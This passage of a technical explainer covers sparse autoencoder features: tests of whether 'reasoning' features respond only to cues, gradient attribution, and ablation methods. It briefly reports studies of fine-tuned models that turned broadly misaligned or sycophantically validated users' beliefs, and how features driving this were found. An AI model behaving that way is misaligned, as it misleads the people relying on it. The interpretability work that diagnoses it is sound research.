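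The share of token-driven features also varies a lot between models. In four further setups with the older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of features were token-driven, and in two of them 57% were context-dependent. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, with 37% and 26% token-driven on the two sets of reasoning examples. So a few words can strongly activate many "reasoning" features in Gemma 3, but far fewer in Gemma 2.

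Choosing the best of eight methods biases the score upward, but chance alone explains little of the result. With 500 passages on each side, a feature that didn't respond at all would reach a d of 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even with eight tries.

A more serious problem is that the paper reports no test with random words. Three stray words in front of a passage make it odd, and some features may respond to that oddness. This matters because adding words at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in the one setup where the researchers compared methods. They also report no test on randomly chosen features, so we don't know whether "reasoning" features depend on single words more than other features do.

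For that same setup, the paper reports that the features' median activation was 26.2 on web text, 68.5 after the best edit and 144.2 on real reasoning text, so the added words closed only about a third of the gap in medians. They closed almost all of the gap in means, which were 416.5, 549.8 and 558.3, but a few very active features dominate those means.

A partial response is also hard to interpret. Words like "therefore" are evidence of reasoning, so a feature that combined many kinds of such evidence would respond somewhat to them. This makes the features that a few words can't explain the most interesting, and the researchers gave these a harder test.

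### Counterexamples written by a language model

They took up to 20 context-dependent features from each of the 14 main setups, 248 in total. For each feature, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated it, and Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature responded to. Gemini then wrote five passages that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and reworded five reasoning passages to avoid the suspected pattern.

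A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation seen on reasoning text. A reworded passage also counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth of that activation. The process stopped once three passages of each kind had met these thresholds, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. None of the features tested in the other eight setups qualified either.

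Some counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on arithmetic problems that began "First, I need to". It was just as active when those words began a passage about someone wiping a table, and inactive on a reworded problem about a girl losing one of her six stamps. Another feature was active on solutions to sums about marbles and seashells, but also on a passage about "the existential dread of a melted snowman".

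Others are weaker because the paper counts "deliberative planning" as reasoning, yet several of the passages it classes as free of reasoning describe practical planning. In one, the writer looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf. In another, the writer checks which car tyre is low. A feature for planning should be active on both.

The reworded passages have the opposite problem, because many keep the arithmetic but lose the planning. In one original, the writer decides what to work out first and notices that "this sounds like a division problem". The reworded version gives only the calculation, dividing the total by the daily use. A feature for deciding what to do next could be active on the original and inactive on the reworded version. These examples are good evidence that the feature doesn't respond to reasoning in general, but they don't show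 that it responds only to phrases.

The paper also reports no positive control, a test of a feature already known to be genuine, so we can't tell how often the test would reject a good feature. Suppose a feature tracked reasoning but was wrong on 10% of the passages written to fool it. Ten rounds give 50 attempts of each kind. If the attempts were independent, the feature would have a 79% chance of failing at least three of each kind, so the full test would usually reject it.

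But most features failed much faster than that. In the paper's breakdown for 153 features, 75% reached three failures of each kind within two rounds. A feature with a 10% error rate would do so only about 0.5% of the time, so a strict stopping rule is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The quality of the passages matters more, and the paper doesn't report having human readers check whether the passages Gemini wrote lacked or preserved reasoning as intended.

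### When a good feature misses a paraphrase

In a related experiment, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) gave a language model passages on which a feature was active, asked it for ten new passages of the same kind, and measured the share that activated the feature. People who didn't know where the passages came from then rated some of the new ones that had failed to activate the feature. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. They gave no high marks to passages written for unrelated features.

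In this experiment, most of the 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with very clear subjects were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 were not, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. So a feature can have a good label and still be inactive on text that fits the label. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays off because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead.

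Given these results, a feature's failure to activate on a reworded passage is weaker evidence that it responds to a cue. But the results can't explain all 248 failures, since only 6% of the clear features did as badly. The comparison is inexact because Tian and colleagues had already excluded features that were rare or unreliable on shortened examples. Their new passages also imitated the originals, while Gemini's avoided the suspected pattern.

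TopK SAEs allow only the $k$ highest-scoring features to be active, so a small change in wording can also turn a feature off by pushing it just below the cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2. Averaged over three dictionary sizes, rare features stayed active on 64.5% of paraphrases when $k$ was 32 and on 49.7% when it was 128. In one of these SAEs, features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

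This problem probably explains few of the failures in the reasoning study, because Gemini reworded the passages on which each feature was most active, and an activation far above the cut-off rarely falls below it by chance.

Passing a paraphrase test can be misleading too. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looks for features linked to five personality traits, using 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The researchers had a language model paraphrase all the texts, and their chosen features still met the selection thresholds. The extraversion feature was active on 446 extraverted texts and 148 of the contrasting ones. The researchers took this to confirm the features' "semantic depth". But a general paraphrase of a text about loving parties will probably still mention parties, so this test is much easier to pass than one with paraphrases written to avoid whatever seems to activate the feature.

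Changing the words may not remove the cue, because some cues are structural. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines features in Llama-3.1-8B that separate good reasoning from bad. Removing the vocabulary barely affected the separation. Three signs of a complete solution were enough to recover most of it: length, a properly closed block of reasoning and a boxed final answer.

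### Why a sparsity penalty can favour cues

The reasoning study also gives a mathematical reason to expect cue features. Suppose that during reasoning, a model's activations $h$ are the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to each other and to $v_1$. Its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets the total strength of the varying part.

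Now suppose that the dictionary already contains all $k$ directions, and the SAE finds the best possible activations $z$ under a sparsity penalty. If $x_i$ is the amount of $h$ along direction $i$, the best activation is

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

This rule shrinks every amount by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varying part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction. If $k$ is large, nearly all of these amounts are too small to survive. The theorem states that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

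$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{u}\,e^{-u^2/2}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

If the cue and the varying part have equal strength ($a = b = 1$) and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the cue's activation is 0.75, so the cue keeps 56% of its squared size. The varying part keeps about 42% if it covers four directions and about 0.2% if it covers 100. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, where a few active features can't capture much of something spread over many directions.

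The proof's assumptions are unrealistic. An SAE's decoder directions are not all at right angles, since its dictionary usually has more entries than the activations have dimensions. The proof also takes the dictionary as given, whereas a real SAE learns it. And real reasoning is unlikely to vary evenly in every direction. If certain steps recur, such as checking an earlier result, an SAE could learn a feature for each.

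More importantly, the mathematics does not require $v_1$ to be a cue. If the model had one stable direction for "reasoning is under way", the same argument would show that the SAE keeps it. The theorem explains why cue features would dominate if reasoning had no such direction, but whether that direction exists has to be tested empirically.

The researchers limit their conclusions to single features chosen by contrastive ranking. They do not rule out that some features respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many features or takes a nonlinear form that no single feature captures. If this information is spread out in the way the theorem assumes, testing features one at a time would find nothing even in a model that reasons well.

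### A small steering test

The same study includes one test of the output, in Gemma-3-12B. It took the three highest-ranked features from one setup and added each one's decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. It then measured accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

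| Feature added | AIME problems solved, out of 30 | GPQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 6 | 13.6% |
| 0 | 3 | 20.2% |
| 578 | 8 | 33.3% |

The paper describes the results as "minimal changes or degradations in accuracy". That description fits feature 578, but feature 1053 cut GPQA accuracy by almost two thirds. The resulting score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. On AIME, the same feature reduced the number of problems solved by only two.

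The researchers used one steering strength and report no comparison with a random direction. Steering that strongly in any direction might have done the same damage, so the table doesn't show whether feature 1053 has a role in reasoning. They treat the test as supplementary and say that steering performance is not a reliable sign of whether a feature represents reasoning.

### Digits that looked like a personality dial

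A badly chosen edit can mislead in the same way as a badly chosen set of examples. In an informal experiment, a researcher fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to take on a personality described by scores in its instructions, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. When the researcher varied the score across ten settings, some features looked like internal controls for personality because their activation followed the score closely, with correlations of up to about 0.9.

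When inspected, the features looked more like features for numbers and quantities, and steering them had little effect on the model's personality. The researcher also built a steering direction from the difference between prompts for high and low levels of the trait, and this did change the model's personality. When the researcher ranked the SAE's features by how well they matched that direction, the number features had a median rank of 7,695, while features that distinguished anxious text from calm text had a median rank of 70.

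The original edit changed the digit and the requested personality together, so it couldn't show which one the features followed. Describing the personality in words, or putting the same digits in a list of prices, would have separated the two. Across 90 of the model's responses, the requested level of neuroticism had almost no correlation with the level the responses expressed (−0.015). So a feature could follow the number almost perfectly while the behaviour did not. This is one person's experiment on one fine-tuned model. By contrast, a less thorough test of refusal found that many features both responded to harmful prompts and matched the direction that changed the behaviour.

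### What a pass or a failure would mean

A feature that passed well-designed tests of this kind would be active on reasoning in unfamiliar wording and inactive on text that only imitates the style of reasoning. Passing would justify the label "reasoning" and make the feature a more reliable monitor, but it would not show that any later layer uses the feature.

A feature that fails the tests may still have a causal role. The reasoning study cites an experiment in which replacing the token that ends a model's thinking with "Wait" substantially raised accuracy on competition mathematics. A feature that made the model more likely to write "Wait" might therefore improve its answers, even if the feature responded only to that word.

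## Estimating causal effect from gradients

Removing features one at a time is practical only for a shortlist. OpenAI's interpretability team typically uses an SAE with about 2 million features, such as the one for a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Removing each feature separately on 70 transcripts would take 140 million runs.

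Researchers who shortlist features by activation may never test the ones that matter most. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses attribution instead. Attribution estimates the effect of removing each feature, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass per transcript to do this for all of them.

### Deriving the estimate

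The loss $L$ is the negative log probability that the model assigns to a completion that shows the behaviour, given a prompt, so a less likely completion has a higher loss.

At token $t$ of the prompt, the model's activations are $a_t$. The amount of activity along feature $i$'s decoder direction $d_i$ (scaled to length 1) is the projection $a_t \cdot d_i$. To remove the feature, replace this projection with its usual value $\bar a \cdot d_i$, where $\bar a$ is the average activation over a wide range of prompts. Call the loss after this replacement $L^{\text{removed}}_{i,t}$. The change in loss is

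$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L^{\text{removed}}_{i,t} - L$$

A positive number means that the completion is less likely without the feature, so the feature was supporting it.

Computing this exactly takes a new run for every feature. The shortcut is the gradient $g_t$, which records how fast the loss changes as each number in $a_t$ changes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the model, gives the gradient at every token in one backward pass. The slope of the loss along the feature's direction is then $g_t \cdot d_i$, and the replacement moves the projection by $(\bar a - a_t) \cdot d_i$. If the slope stays the same over that whole distance, the change in loss is the slope times the distance:

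$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

This estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, and $\delta_{i,t}$ is the feature's attribution. After the backward pass, each extra feature takes only a few multiplications and additions.

Here are three invented features on the same token:

| Feature | Distance above average | Slope of the loss | Attribution |
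| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Returning A to its average would raise the loss by about 1.0, making the completion about 2.7 times less likely. Returning B to its average would make the completion only 1.13 times less likely. Attribution ranks A first, although B ranks first by activation. The feature in the earlier refusal table, which accompanied refusals without affecting them, would have a slope of zero and therefore an attribution of zero.

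Many features contribute to any fluent answer, whatever its content. To remove this shared contribution, Dupre la Tour and Mossing paired each completion that showed the behaviour with one from the same prompt that didn't, and subtracted the second's attribution from the first's. They averaged the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. The result estimates how much each feature pushed the model towards the completion with the behaviour rather than the one without it.

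A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever completion follows. The attributions for two completions can therefore differ only in their gradients. The score uses only activations from before the answer begins, which rules out one alternative explanation for a correlation, that the behaviour activated the feature.

As a simplification, the formula leaves out the SAE's encoder and uses the projection of the whole activation vector onto the feature's decoder direction. Decoder directions overlap, so a feature that is switched off can still have a large projection because of other features. The score therefore strictly describes a direction rather than the feature's own activity.

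### What did push the output, and what could have

Feature C has the steepest slope in the table, so ranking by gradient alone would put it first. Turning C up would make the completion much more likely. But C was at its usual level, so it can't explain why the model wrote this completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using the gradient to find features to steer with, and attribution to find features that caused a given output.

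Even for steering, the gradient's advantage may not hold at larger steering strengths. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares the two scores in an image model. Features chosen by gradient alone gave a larger response at small strengths, but the response levelled off sooner.

The same reasoning favours completions that the model itself has sampled. A gradient can be computed for any text, but if the model would almost never write that text, attribution describes only what makes an unlikely answer slightly less unlikely, not why the model chose it. Attribution on such text can still be a good way to find features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used a handwritten prompt, with some next tokens favoured and others opposed, and sorted GPT-2's features by activation times gradient. This quickly revealed a profanity feature, and forcing it to negative values made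 the model swear much less.

### Two bad behaviours and one shared feature

OpenAI's first case study used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which then also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts to which the model sometimes gave aligned answers and sometimes misaligned ones. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and kept the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. For many of these features, the tokens closest to the feature's direction were obviously related to misconduct, such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

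They then checked the list by steering. They subtracted each feature's direction in the misaligned model to see whether the model behaved better, and added it in a separate aligned model to see whether that model behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers, and random features served as a control. For comparison, they ran the same test on the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. OpenAI's earlier study of misaligned personas used this kind of ranking.

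More features from the attribution list could steer the models, in both directions, and their average effect was larger. The second case study gave the same result. It used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. Of all the features tested, it also steered an aligned model most strongly towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It activated most strongly on long, heated political arguments. Steering with it produced writing that GPT-5 described as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

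They write in a heading that this feature "causes both phenomena". The 53% and 40% come from adding the feature to a model that was behaving well, which shows that it can produce both behaviours but not how much of the original misbehaviour depended on it.

Cues in the output can also mislead attribution, because it measures support for the exact words of a completion. If the misaligned answers were more dramatic than the aligned ones, a feature that promoted dramatic language would score highly even if it didn't affect whether the advice was sound. Grading newly generated answers helps because it measures the behaviour rather than one particular wording, but a grader might also mark an answer down for being incendiary. Pairs of aligned and misaligned answers with matched tone would be a better test.

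### Was it the score or the data?

OpenAI's comparison changed both the ranking method and the data. The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared good and bad answers from one model. Fine-tuning changes many features that have nothing to do with misalignment, so the activation ranking may have done worse because of its data. To produce an activation ranking from the attribution data, the researchers would have had to measure activations on the answers themselves, because activations on the prompt are identical for both answers.

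Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of score on the same data in *Beyond Input Activations*. They asked Gemma 2 9B Instruct questions about short passages and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then ranked features by either average activation or activation times gradient, and set the top-ranked features to zero.

| Features removed | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by activation times gradient |
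| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

The gap is large, but average activation is a weak baseline. It gives high ranks to features that are active on all inputs, and a contrastive ranking would mostly discard those features.

Guo and colleagues compared attribution with stronger baselines. For each task, they chose up to ten features by each of six rules, then removed them on held-out prompts. Features chosen by attribution changed the answer's probability more than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or a probe's weights in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than features chosen by mean difference, the simplest contrastive score, in 24 of the 28, but this advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

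This supports OpenAI's conclusion that attribution finds more features with a causal effect. However, the tasks were simple, such as naming a capital city, and the test somewhat favours attribution because it measures the quantity that attribution estimates.

### Where the straight line goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant from the feature's current value to its average. This assumption can fail when the model's output saturates. Suppose a single feature makes the model almost certain of its answer. The answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the feature's value, which is currently 8 and averages 0. Returning the feature to its average would cut the probability from 99.97% to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69. But at $z = 8$ the loss curve is almost flat, with a slope of −0.0003, so the attribution is only 0.003 and the feature would look irrelevant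 despite its large effect.

Two features that back each other up cause a similar problem. While both are active, the slope for each is close to zero, even if removing both would end the behaviour. The sum of single-feature estimates can therefore be badly wrong for a group. Guo and colleagues removed two different sets of ten features from Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The summed estimates predicted that "Italian" would become more likely in both cases, but its probability fell from 62% to 56% with one set and to 59% with the other.

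The choice of baseline determines what an attribution measures. Suppose feature A has an average of 3, a current value of 5 and a gradient of 0.5. Its attribution is 1.0 measured from its average and 2.5 measured from zero. A feature that is always at 5 has an attribution of zero measured from its average, even if the model could not produce the behaviour without it. The average is therefore a suitable baseline for finding what was unusual about this prompt, and zero is suitable for finding what the model needed.

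### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients deals with a changing slope by measuring it at several points along the way. If $z$ is the feature's value and $\bar z$ its baseline, the estimate with $K$ steps is

$$-(z-\bar z)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right|_{\bar z + \frac{k-1/2}{K}(z-\bar z)}$$

In the saturation example, ten steps give 0.69, which is correct to two decimal places. Published versions place the points slightly differently. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps from a baseline of zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues do the same when they have no second prompt to compare with. Marks, Rager and colleagues found the ordinary estimate accurate for most SAE features in a small model but too low in the earliest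 layers, where integrated gradients improved it considerably.

Each step requires at least one extra pass. Researchers can keep the computation manageable by moving all the features in a layer together, but then each slope also reflects changes in the other features. Moving them one at a time avoids this problem but brings back the computation that attribution was supposed to save.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also uses a single backward pass, but it treats nonlinear functions differently. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = -1.28$ the output is −0.28 and the curve is at its minimum, where the slope is zero. A gradient-based estimate of the input's effect is therefore also zero, although setting the input to zero would change the output from −0.28 to 0. Relevance propagation holds the factor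 constant at its current value of 0.22. The slope is then 0.22, and the estimated contribution is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which matches the input's actual contribution.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied rules like this to language models, using sentences that the model must finish with the correct one of two names. For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary attribution had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, while those from RelP had a correlation of 0.956. On SAE features in a small model, RelP found groups of features about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using much less computation.

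The gains were smaller for attention. The rules hold attention weights fixed, so they miss any effect a feature has through changing those weights, which may explain the difference. The right rules also depend on the model's architecture.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in gradient-based estimates. They replaced the activity of components such as attention heads with its value on an altered prompt, and compared the actual change in output with the estimated change. For the five components that mattered most, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect.

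Most of the error came from curvature in the later layers, not in the component itself. Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which uses the curvature of the loss along the path. A large ratio of this term to the original estimate warns that the estimate may be wrong. On one model, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though most of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

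In the saturation example the ratio is 4, so the warning works, but the correction fails because it raises the estimate only from 0.003 to 0.013. In one experiment the correction increased the error from 22% to 47%, while splitting the path into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

The effects of single SAE features seem to be much easier to estimate. In a smaller test on GPT-2, with about 2,500 features at each of two layers, Zhang and Wang found correlations above 0.999 between attribution and true effect. This is probably because removing one feature changes the activations only slightly. A few large effects can dominate a correlation, however. Guo and colleagues found lower correlations with the size of the effect, at 0.94 in GPT-2, 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, and only 0.60 and 0.57 in two Gemma 2 models. Their estimates had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the single-feature removals that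 had any effect.

Steering changes features by much larger amounts. Guo and colleagues tested whether attribution could pick out, from a shortlist, the feature with the strongest steering effect. It succeeded in all 28 combinations of model and task when they moved each feature by one standard deviation, in 16 when they added the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 when they added five times the maximum. Guessing would be expected to succeed in 3.3. A feature can therefore matter to an output but be a poor choice for strong steering, or the reverse. This makes steering an imperfect check on OpenAI's list, and the case studies don't compare the estimates with the effects of actually removing features.

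Gradients can also be accurate for a different output from the one of interest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared several attribution methods on film reviews in GPT-2. The gradient methods and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, mostly agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at best about 0.28, and they predicted the direction no better than chance. This is probably because the study attributed the output of a separate classifier that read sentiment from the features, so the gradients never passed through the rest of the model, but measured effects on the model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

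*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also uses a classifier, but attaches it to the model's final layer, so the gradients do pass through the layers in between. Features chosen this way had much larger steering effects than features chosen without gradients. They also affected unrelated concepts slightly more, because the score rewards a large effect on the target and has no penalty for effects on anything else.

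## Removing a feature and measuring what changes

Researchers can check an attribution by removing the feature, running the model again and measuring the change. This gives the most direct evidence that the behaviour depended on the feature.

However, the result depends on what replaces the feature, and a small effect doesn't always mean that the feature was unimportant.

### Three ways to replace a feature's value

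Suppose a feature has activation $f_i$ on a token and a researcher changes it to $f_i'$. The decoder simply adds features together, so the model's activations change from $x$ to

$$x' = x - (f_i - f_i')\,d_i$$

Zero ablation sets $f_i'$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over some dataset. A swap, usually called activation patching, sets it to the feature's value on another input.

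Zero and mean ablation are almost the same for a rare feature. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens with a strength of 10, its mean is only 0.1. The two methods differ most for a feature that is always active, and zero ablation then gives later layers a value they never normally receive. The two baselines for attribution also differ most in this case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention.

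Swaps compare two inputs. Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how much the model prefers "are" to "is":

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

The total effect of changing the noun is the difference between the model's preferences on the two inputs. The indirect effect, introduced earlier, is the part that appears when only the feature changes:

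$$\text{total} = m(x_{\text{plural}}) - m(x_{\text{singular}})$$

$$\text{indirect} = m\big(x_{\text{singular}} \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = f_i^{\text{plural}})\big) - m(x_{\text{singular}})$$

Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of the difference that passed through the feature. In the earlier refusal example, this was 55 points out of 90. The shares for all the features don't have to add up to 1, because the later layers are not linear.

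These measurements support different claims from the earlier list of five:

| Measurement | Claim it can support |
| --- | --- |
| Total effect of changing the text | None about a particular feature |
| Zero ablation | Changing the feature can change the behaviour; on these inputs, the behaviour depended on the feature being active |
| Mean ablation | The same, but the behaviour depended on the feature being above or below its usual level |
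| Swap (indirect effect) | On these inputs, part of the difference in behaviour passed through the feature |
| Any of the last three, repeated across contexts and on other behaviours | The dependence is general and specific |

### Choosing a fair baseline

Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature also removes the reconstruction error, so comparing the result with the original model is misleading. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4.0 logits in the original model, 3.1 with the full reconstruction and 2.9 with the reconstruction minus the feature. Removing the feature accounts for only 0.2 of the total drop of 1.1 logits.

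Hoang and colleagues therefore use the reconstruction $\hat x$ as the baseline. If $\phi$ stands for the rest of the model, the effect of removing the feature is

$$\Delta_i = \phi(\hat x - f_i d_i) - \phi(\hat x)$$

The alternative is to keep the reconstruction error in both runs. *Decodability is Not Causality* does this by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original activations:

$$\Delta_i = \phi(x - f_i d_i) - \phi(x)$$

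Either comparison is fair, because the two runs in each comparison differ only by the feature's contribution. The measured effects can still differ between the comparisons, since the later layers respond differently to $x$ and $\hat x$. Keeping the error is better for claims about the model's normal behaviour, because the baseline is then the unmodified model.

The reconstruction error may carry information that the behaviour depends on, in which case removing features will miss part of the mechanism. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests for this in GPT-2 small. It replaces the activations with their average plus the reconstruction error, then compares the loss of performance with that from using the average alone. If performance falls equally far in both cases, the error contained little information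 that the task requires.

### Removing whole groups of features

Marks and colleagues attached SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and looked for the features behind subject–verb agreement. They used gradients to choose a set of features and error terms, called a circuit, then tested it by setting everything outside it to its average. A circuit $C$ gets the score

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

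where $m(M)$ is the full model's performance and $m(\varnothing)$ its performance with everything averaged out. Circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas individual neurons needed about 1,500 parts to account for half. Removing just a few parts of a circuit was enough to destroy the ability, even with all the error terms left in place.

These circuits are good evidence of dependence, but the explanations people can read are less complete. The researchers kept the circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" small enough to label by hand, at 86 parts, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

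The best-known experiment in "Sparse Feature Circuits", called SHIFT, removed features to repair a biased classifier. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found 67 features that affected its accuracy, read examples for each one, and judged that 55 were irrelevant to profession, including many related to gender. They then set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

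| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier's agreement with gender fell almost to the 50% expected by chance, while its accuracy for profession rose. So the classifier had depended on the removed features, and removing them had a fairly specific effect. The researchers did this without any examples of male nurses or female professors. They also tried removing 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data, but accuracy for profession reached only 75.5%.

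A later Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that the task was easier than it looked. It repeated the experiment but removed only 10 of the original 55 features, those from the model's embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't depend on its context. This gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

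The post also describes a new classifier trained on the biographies after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were deleted. It used an earlier layer of the model and reached 93.7% accuracy without any SAE. The post criticises the dataset, not SHIFT, and notes that follow-up studies had promising results on harder data, though still in fairly artificial settings. The original experiment is still a valid test of dependence, but the classifier depended mostly on a handful of gendered words.

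### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Specificity is harder to show when the target and the control are closely related. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests it using facts about the same thing, such as a city's country, language and continent. Researchers give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the features they think encode the continent with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but the same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

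The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target fact as intended. The Iso score is the share of swaps that leave another fact unchanged, averaged over the other facts. The overall score is their mean:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. In Llama2-7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on held-out items and 46.8% on held-out prompt wordings. The best method scored 60.1% and 65.6%, but it had an advantage because the researchers trained it on examples of successful swaps.

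The SAE's overall score of 48.6% is no better than that of a method that changed nothing. Such a method would have a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of nearly 100%, because the test mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so its overall score would be about 50%. But part of the SAE's poor result may come from the baseline problem, since these swaps passed the activations through an imperfect SAE. The SAE was also an early one, with 16,384 features, so the score is weak evidence about newer SAEs.

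A low score can also come from the model rather than the method. Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods tested, as were latitude and longitude. One objection in the Alignment Forum post is that RAVEL assumes a model should keep certain concepts separate when it might not need to. That seems fair, because a model might reasonably use a city's country to work out its language.

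### One feature, many different effects

Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same feature in different contexts rarely shifted Gemma-2-2B's logits in a consistent direction. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, attached after layer 12.

They compared two groups of features. The first came from RAVEL and was involved in recalling which country a city is in. The second came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt: copying a word from a repeated random sequence, giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, applying rules about invented terms such as "storpist", and translating words in a format set by examples. They included a feature in the second group only if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and was similarly consistent across different versions of the prompt.

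The researchers first tested whether the features for prompt-based tasks mattered by removing each task's selected features together, keeping the reconstruction error, on prompts that the model had answered correctly. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of other features with similar activity. The smallest fall was to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. The largest was to 17.9%, compared with 92.1%.

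They then removed features one at a time, using up to 64 contexts for each. Each removal produces a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. If $v_a$ is that list in context $a$, rescaled to length 1, the consistency over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b$$

A value of 1 means removal always shifts the logits in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the directions have little in common overall. When a feature's removal had no consistent direction of effect, the researchers looked for weaker patterns, such as effects that all lie within a few dimensions. They called the effects diffuse if spread over many dimensions, and undefined if none of the categories fitted.

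| Features | Number with enough data | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
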